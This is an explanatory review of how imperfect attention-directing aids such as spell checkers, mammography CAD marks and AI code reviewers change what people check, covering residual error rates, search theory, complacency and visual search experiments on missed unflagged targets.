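# Missed Errors in Unflagged Regions: How Imperfect Attention-Directing Aids Change What People Check

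## What an attention-directing aid does and how it can fail

An attention-directing aid marks some regions of an image, a text or a program as worth checking and leaves the rest unmarked. A spell checker underlines words in red, and other aids draw a marker over a suspicious patch of a mammogram or attach a comment to a line of code. Psychologists who study visual search call such a mark a cue, and radiologists call it a prompt; "flag" covers both. People who use these aids tend to find more of the flagged errors. Since the 1990s researchers have also asked about the errors the aid leaves unflagged, which people may be less likely to find than they would without the aid.

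Suppose a programmer must review a colleague's 400-line change before it goes into a product. An AI reviewer has already flagged 20 of the lines. In this invented example, ten of the lines contain an error, and the AI has flagged seven of them. The other 13 flags are on lines without errors, and 380 lines have no flag.

| | Line contains an error | Line is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit: 7 | False alarm: 13 |
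| **Unflagged** | Aid miss: 3 | Correct silence: 377 |

The programmer can see whether the aid flagged a line but has to work out whether the line contains an error. An unflagged line could be correct or could contain an error the aid missed, and the absence of a flag looks the same in both cases.

### The terms

The aid's *hit rate* is the share of real errors that it flags, here seven of ten, or 70%. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound regions that it flags, here 13 of 390, or about 3%. Still, 13 of the 20 flags are wrong because sound lines far outnumber faulty ones. The *prevalence* of errors is how common they are before anyone sees a flag, here ten in 400, or 2.5%. The *residual error rate* is the probability that an unflagged region contains an error, here three in 380.

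Hit rate and false-alarm rate rise and fall together when the maker of an aid changes how much suspicion it takes to trigger a flag. Comparing aids fairly requires a measure that doesn't depend on this setting, such as *d-prime*. It is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For the aid in the example, that gives 0.52 minus −1.83, or about 2.4; an aid that flagged at random would score zero. If the maker lowers the threshold for a flag and improves nothing else, d-prime stays the same, on the usual assumption that the aid's scores for sound and faulty lines form two bell curves of equal width. The aid could then catch nine of the ten errors, but it would flag about 55 sound lines instead of 13. People also have a d-prime and their own threshold for calling something an error, which psychologists call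 the *criterion*.

*Coverage* is the share of the material that the aid examined. If the AI reviewer skipped a 100-line configuration file in a 400-line change because it does not handle that format, its coverage is 75%. Coverage is easy to overlook because the skipped lines look the same on the screen as lines the AI reviewer examined and passed.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separates two ways a person can respond to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a flag, as when the programmer stops at flagged line 212 and traces what the function does. *Reliance* is taking no action when there is no flag, as when the programmer scrolls past lines 213 to 260 because none of them is flagged. The distinction came out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students judged a visual signal with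 the help of a warning indicator and kept responding to its warnings even when these carried no information. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" phenomenon), and the aid's misses reduce reliance.

Reliance on an aid can be sensible. If 377 of 380 unflagged lines are sound, the aid should save some effort on them. *Complacency* means checking an aid's output less than its reliability warrants. If an aid is known to miss three errors in ten, a programmer who approves the change after reading only the 20 flagged lines is complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds complacency where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as happens on most working days.

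A person can also neglect unflagged material without having a settled opinion of the aid. *Attention narrowing* means looking less, or not at all, outside the flagged regions, as when a programmer reads only the flagged lines and a few lines on either side of each. *Early quitting* means ending the search sooner than one would have without the aid. For example, a programmer who would have spent 40 minutes reviewing a code change might stop after 25, having dealt with the last flag. Either habit can turn an aid miss into a *reader miss*, a real error that the person fails to report.

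### Why people miss errors in plain view

Even without the aid, the programmer would have overlooked some of the three errors it missed. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, call such lapses "looked but failed to see" errors, a phrase from road-safety research, where drivers insist after a collision that they did look towards the motorcyclist. They occur even in simple laboratory tasks. People searching for a letter T among Ls miss it on 5 to 10% of the trials that contain one, even though the display stays in front of them until they answer.

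The eyes rest on one spot for a fifth to a quarter of a second before moving on. In one sample display, the region around that spot where a person could identify a target holds about 17 letters. At the highest proposed processing rate, 40 to 50 items a second, the person can process at most 8 to 12 of them before the eyes move. At the more plausible rate of 20 a second, the person can process four or five. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2023) reports that, as a result, even when a target lies within a degree or two of where the eyes are resting, the chance that they go to it next is only about 50%.

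People can also look at an item and fail to recognize it. In one set of experiments, people searched the same display for specific objects (this shoe, this bell) and for whole categories (any fruit, any animal). They missed far more of the category targets, although nothing suggests that they looked at them less often. Wolfe and colleagues' explanation is that people drop an item and move on if recognizing it takes too long, and that a run of quick recognitions shortens the time they allow. When the experimenters made the specific objects much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones. It is a reasonable guess that the same holds for code, in which case reviewers will be more likely to miss a subtle logic error on a page that also contains obvious slips.

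What people are looking for also affects what they notice. About half of the people who count the white-shirted team's passes in a well-known film fail to report an actor in a black gorilla suit who walks through the game. Radiologists searching a lung scan for small white nodules missed a gorilla that experimenters had inserted in the image, although eye tracking showed that they had almost always looked at it or close by. Searching for small white things draws attention away from large black ones. A flag guides attention in a similar way, but the guidance comes from outside the person.

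People also don't keep a reliable record of their search. Wolfe's review describes evidence that attention has some tendency to avoid places it has just visited, but not enough to mark every rejected item, as early theories of search had assumed it did. People are also bad at knowing where they have looked. They seldom notice what they have missed, because they get a rough impression of the whole scene whether or not they have examined its parts. A programmer who reaches line 400 has a rough impression of all 400 lines but cannot say which ones they read properly.

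Without a checklist to complete, people need another way to decide when to stop searching. In current models, an urge to quit builds until it crosses a threshold, which falls after a correct "nothing here" and rises after a miss. These models predict stopping times well in the laboratory, where people repeat the same search hundreds of times and learn at once when they were wrong. Wolfe points out that nobody has shown how people set the threshold for one-off searches in ordinary life. Code review is more like these ordinary searches, since a missed error may surface months later or never. A reviewer given a list of 20 flags could simply stop when the flags run out.

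These failures get worse when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a classic result from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. Experience does not remove it. Wolfe lists radiologists, airport security officers, fingerprint examiners and lifeguards among the people who show it.

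The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while the difference in d-prime was small (0.13) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before, but they need more evidence before they report one. The 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to give that answer. The shift may therefore be smaller in jobs without instant feedback than in the laboratory.

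Researchers disagree about how much stopping too early contributes to missed rare targets. In the leading account, rarity shifts both the threshold for calling an item a target and the threshold for giving up the search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that the quitting threshold is not the cause when people search changing displays. The dispute matters for remedies because making people search longer will help only if they were stopping too soon.

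Prevalence in these experiments is a share of displays, but in the code example it is a share of lines, so the percentages do not carry over directly. The effect probably still runs in the same direction, with rarer errors missed more often. Wolfe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to proofreading, where typos are rare among words and the reader wants to be done. An aid that works makes the errors it leaves behind rarer still. In the example, they fall from 2.5% of all lines to less than 1% of the unflagged ones, so even a diligent reader who distrusts the aid faces a harder search in the unflagged lines than in the original 400.

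### Where the question arose

The military met this problem in the 1990s, when engineers were developing helmet-mounted displays that lay symbols over a soldier's view of the terrain, including arrows that point to a target. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them military, search images of hilly country for tanks, soldiers and land mines in a virtual-reality room. An arrow pointed toward half of the targets and became a frame once the target came into view. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which participants had been told to report before anything else. The arrow helped them find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the device, an effect the researchers call cognitive tunneling.

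The device in the experiment was unexpected as well as unflagged. People found expected targets more often regardless of priority, so surprise may explain part of the drop in detection. The experimenters knew that similar failures occurred with displays that flagged nothing, since pilots landing with flight data projected in front of the windshield had failed to notice an airplane on the runway. Two years later, Yeh (2000) reported in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that the tunneling depended on how reliable the cue was, which turned attention to the aid's error rates.

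On June 29, 1998, the FDA (1998), the US regulator of medical devices, announced its approval of the M1000 ImageChecker, a computer system that marks suspicious parts of a mammogram for the radiologist. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, the radiologist is meant to read the film in the usual way first, then look at the regions the computer has marked and recheck those places on the film. In the studies behind the approval, detection rose from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers. Reading the film first is a safeguard because flags that arrive after a full search cannot narrow it. The safeguard fails if a busy reader, knowing that the flags are coming, rushes the first search.

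A spell checker that only compares words with a dictionary will miss "form" where the writer meant "from", so a page without red underlines can still contain errors. Wolfe and colleagues use the spell checker to illustrate two dangers of computer help. Users ignore a system whose suggestions are often wrong, and with a very reliable one they may lose the skill they need when it fails.

The same design has since spread to material that people find much harder to check. AI code reviewers comment on specific lines of a code change, and some AI assistants highlight phrases in an answer that seem doubtful or that a web search fails to support. In both cases, a person has to decide how to treat the parts that aren't marked.

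### Two claims

An attention-directing aid can help people find more errors overall while making them less likely to find the errors it doesn't flag. The *unflagged cost* is the drop in people's detection of these unflagged errors compared with their detection of the same errors without the aid. Suppose a document contains ten errors and the aid flags seven. Reviewers working alone find each error half the time, or five on average. With the aid, they find 90% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones, or 7.2 on average. They find more errors in total, but the unflagged cost is 20 percentage points. To measure this cost, a study must report detection of unflagged errors separately and include an unaided group, since people may miss those errors simply because they are hard to find.

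The second claim is that readers believe unflagged material has been verified. Either claim could be true without the other. A flag can draw readers' eyes away from a line they have no opinion about, and reviewers may think the unflagged lines are clean but read them anyway because they have to sign off on the change. Detection scores alone can't show what readers believe, so researchers have to ask them what they think a missing flag means, or observe what they do with unflagged material when checking takes time or effort. Researchers also have to separate the belief that an unflagged line is probably sound, which is correct for 377 lines in 380, from the belief that the aid examined the line and passed it, which is false for the 100 lines of a configuration file that the aid never opened.

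## What the absence of a flag should tell a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that an unflagged line contains an error. The same calculation works for an unmarked patch of a mammogram, and psychologists have used a version of it to model how people treat news headlines without warning tags.

### The residual error rate

Write p for the prevalence of errors, h for the aid's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate. A share p(1 − h) of all lines contains an error that the aid missed. A share (1 − p)(1 − f) is sound and has no flag. The residual error rate is the first share divided by the two together:

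residual error rate = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the programmer with the 400-line change and its ten errors switches to another AI reviewer, which catches 75% of errors and flags 10% of sound lines. On average it will flag 7.5 of the errors and 39 of the 390 sound lines, so only 16% of the 46.5 flagged lines contain an error. Such low rates are common in warnings about rare events, even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995). The 353.5 unflagged lines contain 2.5 errors, a rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.5% for the whole change.

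A missing flag is therefore a good reason to trust any single line, but a much weaker reason to trust the unflagged lines as a group, which still hold a quarter of all the errors. If the aid misses each error independently, the chance that it caught all ten is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The programmer can then be more than 99% sure that any given unflagged line is correct, and also 94% sure that at least one of them is wrong.

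The false-alarm rate hardly affects the residual error rate when errors are rare. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 3% would only lower the residual rate from 0.71% to 0.66%. The prevalence of errors matters much more. If the same aid reviewed a hastily written change with 40 errors in 400 lines, 3% of the unflagged lines would contain an error, a higher rate than the first change had before any review. A programmer who learned to trust the aid on a careful colleague's code will trust it too much here, with nothing on the screen to indicate the higher risk.

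### Lines the aid never examined

The formula holds only if the aid examined every line. If it examined only a share c of the lines (its coverage), and errors are as common in those lines as in the rest, the overall hit rate falls to ch and the overall false-alarm rate to cf. With c = 0.5, the same aid catches 37.5% of all errors, and the residual error rate rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%.

That 1.7% is an average of two very different groups of lines.

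| | Lines | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23.25 | 3.75 | 16% |
| Examined and passed | 176.75 | 1.25 | 0.7% |
| Never examined | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

Lines the aid never examined are as likely to contain an error as they were before it ran, and they contain four-fifths of the unflagged errors. A programmer who assumes the aid examined every unflagged line will underestimate the error rate in half the file by a factor of three and a half. The underestimate may be even larger, because an aid tends to skip what it can't handle, such as code for an unusual file format, and the programmer may have found that code hard to write as well.

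### How to divide the reading time

A flagged line is 23 times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one, so a sensible reader gives it more time. Analysts working for the US Navy solved the problem of how much more in the 1940s, while studying how to divide a search for something like an enemy submarine. Bernard Koopman described the theory in a confidential 1946 report and completed a public version in the journal *Operations Research* (Koopman, 1957).

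The theory usually takes the chance of finding a target after searching a place for time t to be 1 − exp(−kt), where k is a constant for how quickly the searcher notices things. This follows if every further second gives the searcher the same small chance of noticing a target they haven't noticed yet. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives the formula for a ship or aircraft that crosses an area along random paths and so covers some of the same water twice. That seems a fair description of people too, since they remember poorly where they have looked.

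Each extra second spent searching a place adds less to the chance of finding something there than the one before. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the best plan as always putting the next bit of effort where the rate of return is highest. The searcher starts with the most likely place and stays until its return falls to that of the second most likely, then divides the effort between the two until a third becomes worth searching.

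The best search plan may leave some areas unsearched. Braga works through a two-hour search of four equal areas, with a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of containing the target. Dividing the two hours equally gives a 39.4% chance of finding the target, and spending them all on the likeliest area gives a 34.6% chance. The best plan gives a 45.5% chance by spending about 60, 42 and 18 minutes on the first three areas and none on the fourth, despite its 10% chance of containing the target. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) explains that, in general, every region has a threshold below which the best plan spends no effort on it, and that the threshold depends on how much effort is available.

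For the programmer, the return on another second spent on a line is the probability that the line contains an error, times k, times exp(−kt), where t is the time already spent on it. This starts at 0.161k for a flagged line and 0.0071k for an unflagged one. The return on a flagged line falls to the starting return on an unflagged one when exp(−kt) reaches 1/23, which takes ln(23)/k, or about 3.1/k. The programmer should spend that long on each flagged line before checking any unflagged ones.

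Suppose a programmer who spends ten seconds on a faulty line has a 63% chance of noticing the error, so 1/k is ten seconds. Each flagged line then gets a head start of 31 seconds, which takes 24 minutes for all 46.5 flagged lines. A programmer with only 20 minutes should not read the unflagged lines. A programmer with 40 minutes should spread the remaining 16 evenly over all 400 lines, at 2.4 seconds each. This programmer will find on average 97% of the flagged errors and 21% of the unflagged ones, or 7.8 errors in total.

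Without the aid, the programmer would spend the same 40 minutes evenly, at six seconds a line, and find 45% of all the errors, or 4.5 of them. The aid therefore lowers detection of the errors it missed from 45% to 21%, a drop of 24 percentage points, even though the programmer makes no mistakes in dividing their time.

Concentrating on flagged lines helps only because the flags carry information. In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a search planner has no idea where in an area a target lies and has enough effort to sweep half of it. A random search spread over the whole area finds the target about 39% of the time, while the same effort concentrated in a third of the area finds it about 26% of the time. Likewise, if an aid flagged lines at random, the programmer would do best to read them all equally. If an aid had a hit rate of 100%, the unflagged lines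 would contain nothing to find, and the programmer should ignore them. People seem able to ignore places where they know there is nothing to find. In *The footprints of visual attention during search* (2004), when a box marked the only one of eight places where a bright target could appear, the analysis found no sign that observers used information from the other seven. The same was true when boxes marked the seven places where the target could not be, so the boxes themselves weren't drawing attention.

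The 1 − exp(−kt) rule is a simplification, and de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, warned that it has "definite drawbacks" outside the military uses it came from. Code is probably one of the harder cases. A reviewer may need a minute to work out what a function is for before they can spot an error in it, so at 2.4 seconds a line they would find almost nothing. It would be better to read a few unflagged functions properly and skip the others. Reviewers will also miss some errors however long they look, because they don't know the rule that the code breaks.

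The best plan also doesn't depend on knowing when the time will run out. Braga notes that a searcher who follows it will have used the time as well as possible, whether they stop early or go on longer than expected. For a programmer, this means starting with the flags. Reading everything first, as radiologists are meant to do with the ImageChecker, is less efficient in theory, but it guards against the habit of stopping at the last flag, which the theory doesn't account for.

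A search plan also depends on the searcher's beliefs about where the target is, which may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a searcher's actual chance of success from the chance they calculate using those beliefs. The best plan in the classical theory maximizes the calculated chance. Suppose the aid examined only half the lines but the programmer thinks it examined them all. After 40 minutes of following the plan correctly, the programmer will have found 5.8 errors and will estimate that 1.8 remain in the unflagged lines, when 4.1 do. Labeling the lines the aid skipped, with no other change to the aid, would let the programmer find 6.4 errors in the same time.

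### When an aid does more good than harm

Whether an aid's help with the errors it flags outweighs the unflagged cost depends on how often it is right. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied computer aids for mammography by splitting the reader's failures into those that happen when the aid has marked the cancer and those that happen when it has not. The same split gives a break-even point. Let d0 be the share of errors that people find unaided, df the share of flagged errors they find, and du the share of unflagged errors they find when they have the aid. With the aid they find h × df + (1 − h) × du of all errors. This equals d0 when the hit rate is

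h* = (d0 − du) / (df − du)

The aid helps on balance when the share of errors it flags is above h*. With the invented figures from the earlier document example (readers find 50% of errors unaided, and 90% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones with the aid), h* is one-third, well below the 70% of errors that the aid flags. Visual search experiments have measured all three detection rates.

The formula weights every error equally. In the document example, readers with the aid find 2.8 more of the seven errors it flags and 0.6 fewer of the three it misses. The aid therefore does more harm than good if the errors it misses are, on average, more than about 4.7 times as serious as those it flags. This is quite possible for a code-review aid that is good at spotting unused variables and poor at spotting security holes.

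Holding du fixed in the formula while the aid improves gives the wrong answer. Suppose the programmer's aid now catches 95% of errors, with the same 10% false-alarm rate. The flagged lines are now 138 times as likely to contain an error as the unflagged ones, and the head start grows from 3.1/k to 4.9/k. With 1/k at ten seconds, that uses all but a few seconds of the 40 minutes. The programmer finds 9.4 errors instead of 7.8, but almost none of the errors the aid missed. The unflagged cost rises from 24 points to 45, even though the programmer still divides the time perfectly. A better aid leaves fewer errors unflagged, but the programmer is more likely to miss each one.

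Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might also respond to a more dependable aid "by unconsciously becoming less attentive". They add that this may not happen in breast screening, because cancers are rare and the aid misses few of them, so readers might not see enough misses to notice an improvement. By the same argument, readers would be slow to notice if the aid got worse.

At least in the formula, the damage has a limit. If people find none of the unflagged errors, du is zero and h* becomes d0/df, which is 56% with the figures above. An aid that catches more than 56% of errors would leave these readers better off on average even if they never looked at an unflagged line. The improvement has a limit too, which Strigini and colleagues derive. However good the aid becomes, readers will still overlook or dismiss some of the errors it flags, and only a change in the readers can reduce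 that share.

### When the aid and the reader miss the same errors

The calculations so far treat every error as equally hard to find, but some are obvious and others subtle, and the aid may miss the same ones as the person. Suppose that five of the ten errors are obvious and five are subtle. The programmer alone finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or half overall. Suppose also that the programmer can use either of two aids, each of which flags seven of the errors. With either aid, the programmer acts on 90% of correct flags and reads unflagged lines as carefully as they would without it.

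The first aid catches obvious and subtle errors equally often. It misses 1.5 of each, and the programmer finds half of those three, for a total of 7.8 errors found. The second aid catches all five obvious errors and two subtle ones. It misses three subtle errors, of which the programmer finds only 0.6, for a total of 6.9. The two aids have the same hit rate, but the programmer finds nearly one fewer error with the second. An aid that caught all five subtle errors and only two obvious ones would bring the total to 8.7.

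Strigini and colleagues express this as a covariance. The probability that both the aid and the reader miss a cancer is the product of their two miss rates plus a term that is positive when they tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the product is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the covariance adds another 9 points for the second aid. They also show that reducing the aid's misses helps more on difficult cases. In their invented but realistic figures, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses tenfold on the easy cases, which make up nine in ten, lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cases without a flag. The same improvement on the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1%.

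Shared misses can also mislead a researcher. With the second aid, the programmer finds 20% of the three unflagged errors, the same share as without it. A researcher who compared that 20% with the 50% of all errors the programmer finds unaided would wrongly conclude that the aid lowered detection of unflagged errors by 30 points.

An aid's miss can hurt only a person who would otherwise have found the error. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalyzed the decisions of 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, summarize the result, which was that on difficult cancers the aid lowered detection only among the more able readers. Their explanation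 is that an able reader notices something, hesitates, and then dismisses it because the aid did not mark it. A less able reader would have missed the cancer anyway.

How much a reader's judgment overlaps with an aid's depends partly on what information each has. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people do a tracking task while also watching a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm had the same, partly the same or entirely separate information. The more their information overlapped, the worse they did together, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the overlapping conditions were probably closer to real life. An AI reviewer that reads the same 400 lines as the programmer has this kind of overlap, but one that also ran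 the code would add new information.

### Where to set the threshold

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that the threshold that makes an aid most accurate on its own is generally the wrong one when the aid works with a person. Sorkin and Woods modeled the alarm and the operator, in places like control rooms and flight decks, as two noisy, partly correlated channels. The pair's performance depended heavily on how well the alarm's threshold fitted the operator's way of monitoring, and they concluded that makers could gain a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account.

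The programmer's aid illustrates the reason. Its hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a d-prime of about 2. The table keeps d-prime fixed, varies only the threshold, and assumes the programmer divides 40 minutes in the best way. "Wrong calls" are the aid's misses plus its false alarms.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Lines flagged | Aid's wrong calls | Errors the programmer finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
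| 19% | 0.2% | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 10% | 47 | 42 | 7.8 |
| 85% | 18% | 78 | 71 | 8.1 |
| 97% | 47% | 193 | 184 | 6.9 |

The top row has the fewest wrong calls this aid can make, but it is the least useful to the programmer because a missed error may make the whole search fail, while a false alarm wastes only half a minute. In the bottom row, the aid flags so many lines that the programmer runs out of time to check them properly. The third of the four rows gives the best result, and there the programmer reads no unflagged lines.

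These figures understate the harm from false alarms because they assume that the programmer gives every flag the attention warranted by its 11% or 16% chance of being right. After many false alarms, people often give flags less attention than that. The best threshold in practice is therefore likely to be stricter than the one in the third row.

The best setting may also differ from person to person. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct short texts with a simulated spell checker at two settings. The sensitive setting marked every misspelled or misused word and many correct ones, while the strict setting marked fewer correct words but missed errors such as "there" for "their". The spell checker made the same total number of mistakes at both settings. On easy texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker ones did better with the strict one.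 On difficult texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better ones did about the same with either. This evidence is only suggestive, because the simple link between ability and threshold was statistically significant in just one of eight tests, and that test measured ability from the same texts. Letting people choose would not have solved the problem, since those who preferred one setting were no more likely than chance to prefer the one that suited them.

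### Complacency and sensible economy

If a perfect reader can miss 79% of the unflagged errors, a missed error doesn't prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki made a related objection in 2000, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling someone's behavior complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. To show complacency, a researcher first has to work out how much checking was warranted given the aid's reliability.

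*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention and finds the most efficient. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, which fits the usual account of complacency, but their improvement over time does not. In that task the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. In the code example it changes steeply with the hit rate, so a benchmark from one task can't be assumed to apply to another.

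A benchmark based on the best possible division of time splits the drop in detection of unflagged errors into two parts. Suppose programmers in the 40-minute review find 45% of a set of errors unaided, but only 10% of the same errors when the aid misses them. Programmers who divided their time as well as possible would still lose 24 of those 35 points. The other 11 might reflect complacency, but they could also have another cause. A programmer who doesn't know that the aid skipped half the file will check that half too little, and telling them which lines it skipped would help more than telling them to be vigilant.

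A more revealing test is to change the conditions and see whether people respond. Someone who skips unflagged lines after weighing the effort of reading them against the risk of missing an error should read more of them when the code comes from a less careful author, when a weaker aid replaces the old one, or when they hear that the aid failed to open a file. Someone who reads only the flagged lines whatever the circumstances is not weighing effort against risk.

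How much to check also depends on how serious a missed error would be. After dealing with the flags, a programmer who keeps reading the unflagged lines finds about one error every 24 minutes at first, and fewer after that. If an error that reaches customers takes an engineer a day to trace and fix, those 24 minutes are worthwhile and stopping at the last flag is complacent. If the likely errors are misspelled log messages, stopping is reasonable. The programmer and the company may disagree about when to stop, because stopping early saves the programmer time and leaves someone else to deal with the error.

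## Visual search experiments in which a flag sometimes misses the target

Even the perfect reader in the 40-minute code review lost 24 points of detection on unflagged errors, but only experiments can show how much real people lose. Psychologists have mostly used visual search experiments, because the experimenter can control how many displays contain a target, how many targets get a flag and how often a flag marks something harmless. The experimenter can also show people the same displays without flags, to measure how much flags reduce detection of unflagged targets. The earliest studies did not quite have that comparison.

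### The arrow and the nuclear device

In the helmet-display experiment for the US Army, Yeh and colleagues had each person complete 400 searches. Each search contained a tank, a soldier or a land mine, and in 40 of them a nuclear device also stood within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier or the device. The experimenters gave the device more contrast with the terrain than the other targets had.

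People found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. They found the device, the object that mattered most, 72% of the time when it stood near a soldier but only 53% of the time when it stood near a tank. The arrow did help people find land mines much faster, but not more often, since they found almost all of the mines with or without it.

The 19-point difference probably overstates what a reader loses by having flags. The arrow helped people notice the tank first, and each search ended with the first object they reported, so someone who reported the tank had no chance to look for the device afterwards. A programmer who has dealt with a flagged line can read on. The response times fit this explanation. People reported devices near tanks slightly faster than they reported the tanks, as they would if they could only report a device by noticing it first. The experiment also never showed a device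 near a tank without an arrow, so some of the difference could come from the tanks themselves, which may catch the eye more than soldiers do.

Yeh and colleagues also compared symbols that stayed aligned with the terrain as the head turned with symbols that stayed in one place on the display. People found more of the devices with the aligned symbols, but the difference was reliable only in searches with a soldier. Those searches had no arrow, so the arrow's format can't be the cause. In *Target cuing in visual search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) explored the question further in two experiments on display format and how strongly people expected a target.

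Yeh then varied how often the arrow was right. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets, with cues that were correct either every time or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped people less with expected targets but also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) later weighed the clutter that a helmet-mounted cue adds to the view against the time people lose looking down at a handheld one.

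### Letters in noise

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used a task with no competing second target. Their 47 observers looked for a letter T among Ls on a background of visual noise while a camera tracked their eyes. For some observers, a simulated mammography aid marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

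In the first experiment the letters were hard to see, so a mark mainly showed observers where to look. They found 97% of the marked Ts and 56% of the unmarked ones, compared with 81% of the Ts without marks. The unflagged cost was therefore 25 points. In the second experiment the letters were easy to see but hard to tell apart, so a mark mainly helped observers decide what they were looking at. The marks brought no reliable benefit, and observers missed unmarked Ts about as often as they missed Ts without the aid.

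The two experiments had 47 people between them, so a modest drop in performance in the second could have gone undetected. The difference between the experiments still makes sense, because someone who can see every letter without effort loses little by looking directly at fewer of them. The first experiment is probably the better guide to code review. Lines of code are easy to see, like the letters in the second display, but a reviewer can't take in 400 lines at a glance and has to read each one to judge it.

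In both experiments, eye tracking showed that observers with marks examined a smaller share of the display than observers without them. The size of that share depends on how large an area the researcher counts as seen around each point where the eyes rest. A larger area makes everyone look more thorough and can shrink the difference between the groups, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any percentage. Lower coverage also doesn't necessarily mean more missed targets, since coverage fell in the second experiment but detection of unmarked Ts did not.

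According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Drew thought that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. But the detection rates from the first experiment show a net benefit. The aid marked three-quarters of the Ts, and observers with marks found about 87% of all Ts, compared with 81% without. The 25-point drop in detection of unmarked Ts offset about half of the gain on marked ones. Drew may have had both experiments in mind, or mistakes on displays without a T. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) later found a similar pattern with mammograms, where people more often got a mass wrong when it fell outside the prompt.

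### Reliable and unreliable flags

Twelve years after that experiment, Drew and two other researchers tested whether a misplaced flag makes people give up sooner, and whether that depends on how often the flags are right (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024, *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*). They recruited 176 people, nearly all online, and analyzed 163. They excluded five who did no better than guessing and eight who repeatedly ran out the 20-second limit, probably because they had left the task.

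Each person saw 300 displays of 12 letters in noise that imitated breast tissue. One display in three contained a T, and the rest contained only Ls. One group saw no flags. In the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. On displays with a T, the circle was on the T 75% of the time for the "reliable" group and 25% of the time for the "unreliable" group. The experimenters told both groups only that the circle would sometimes be on the target. After 50 practice displays, nobody was told whether their answers were right.

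| | No flags | Reliable flags | Unreliable flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the flag was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the flag was on an L | 63% (no flag) | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time to answer "absent" with a flag on an L | 4.4 s (no flag) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to answer "absent" with no flag | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

Reliable flags raised the overall share of Ts found by 15 points without increasing false reports. But when the flag was on the wrong letter, the share found was 21 points lower with reliable flags than without flags. People with reliable flags also stopped searching sooner when there was no T. Unreliable flags had neither effect, and the 67% of Ts people found with them was not reliably different from the 63% people found without flags.

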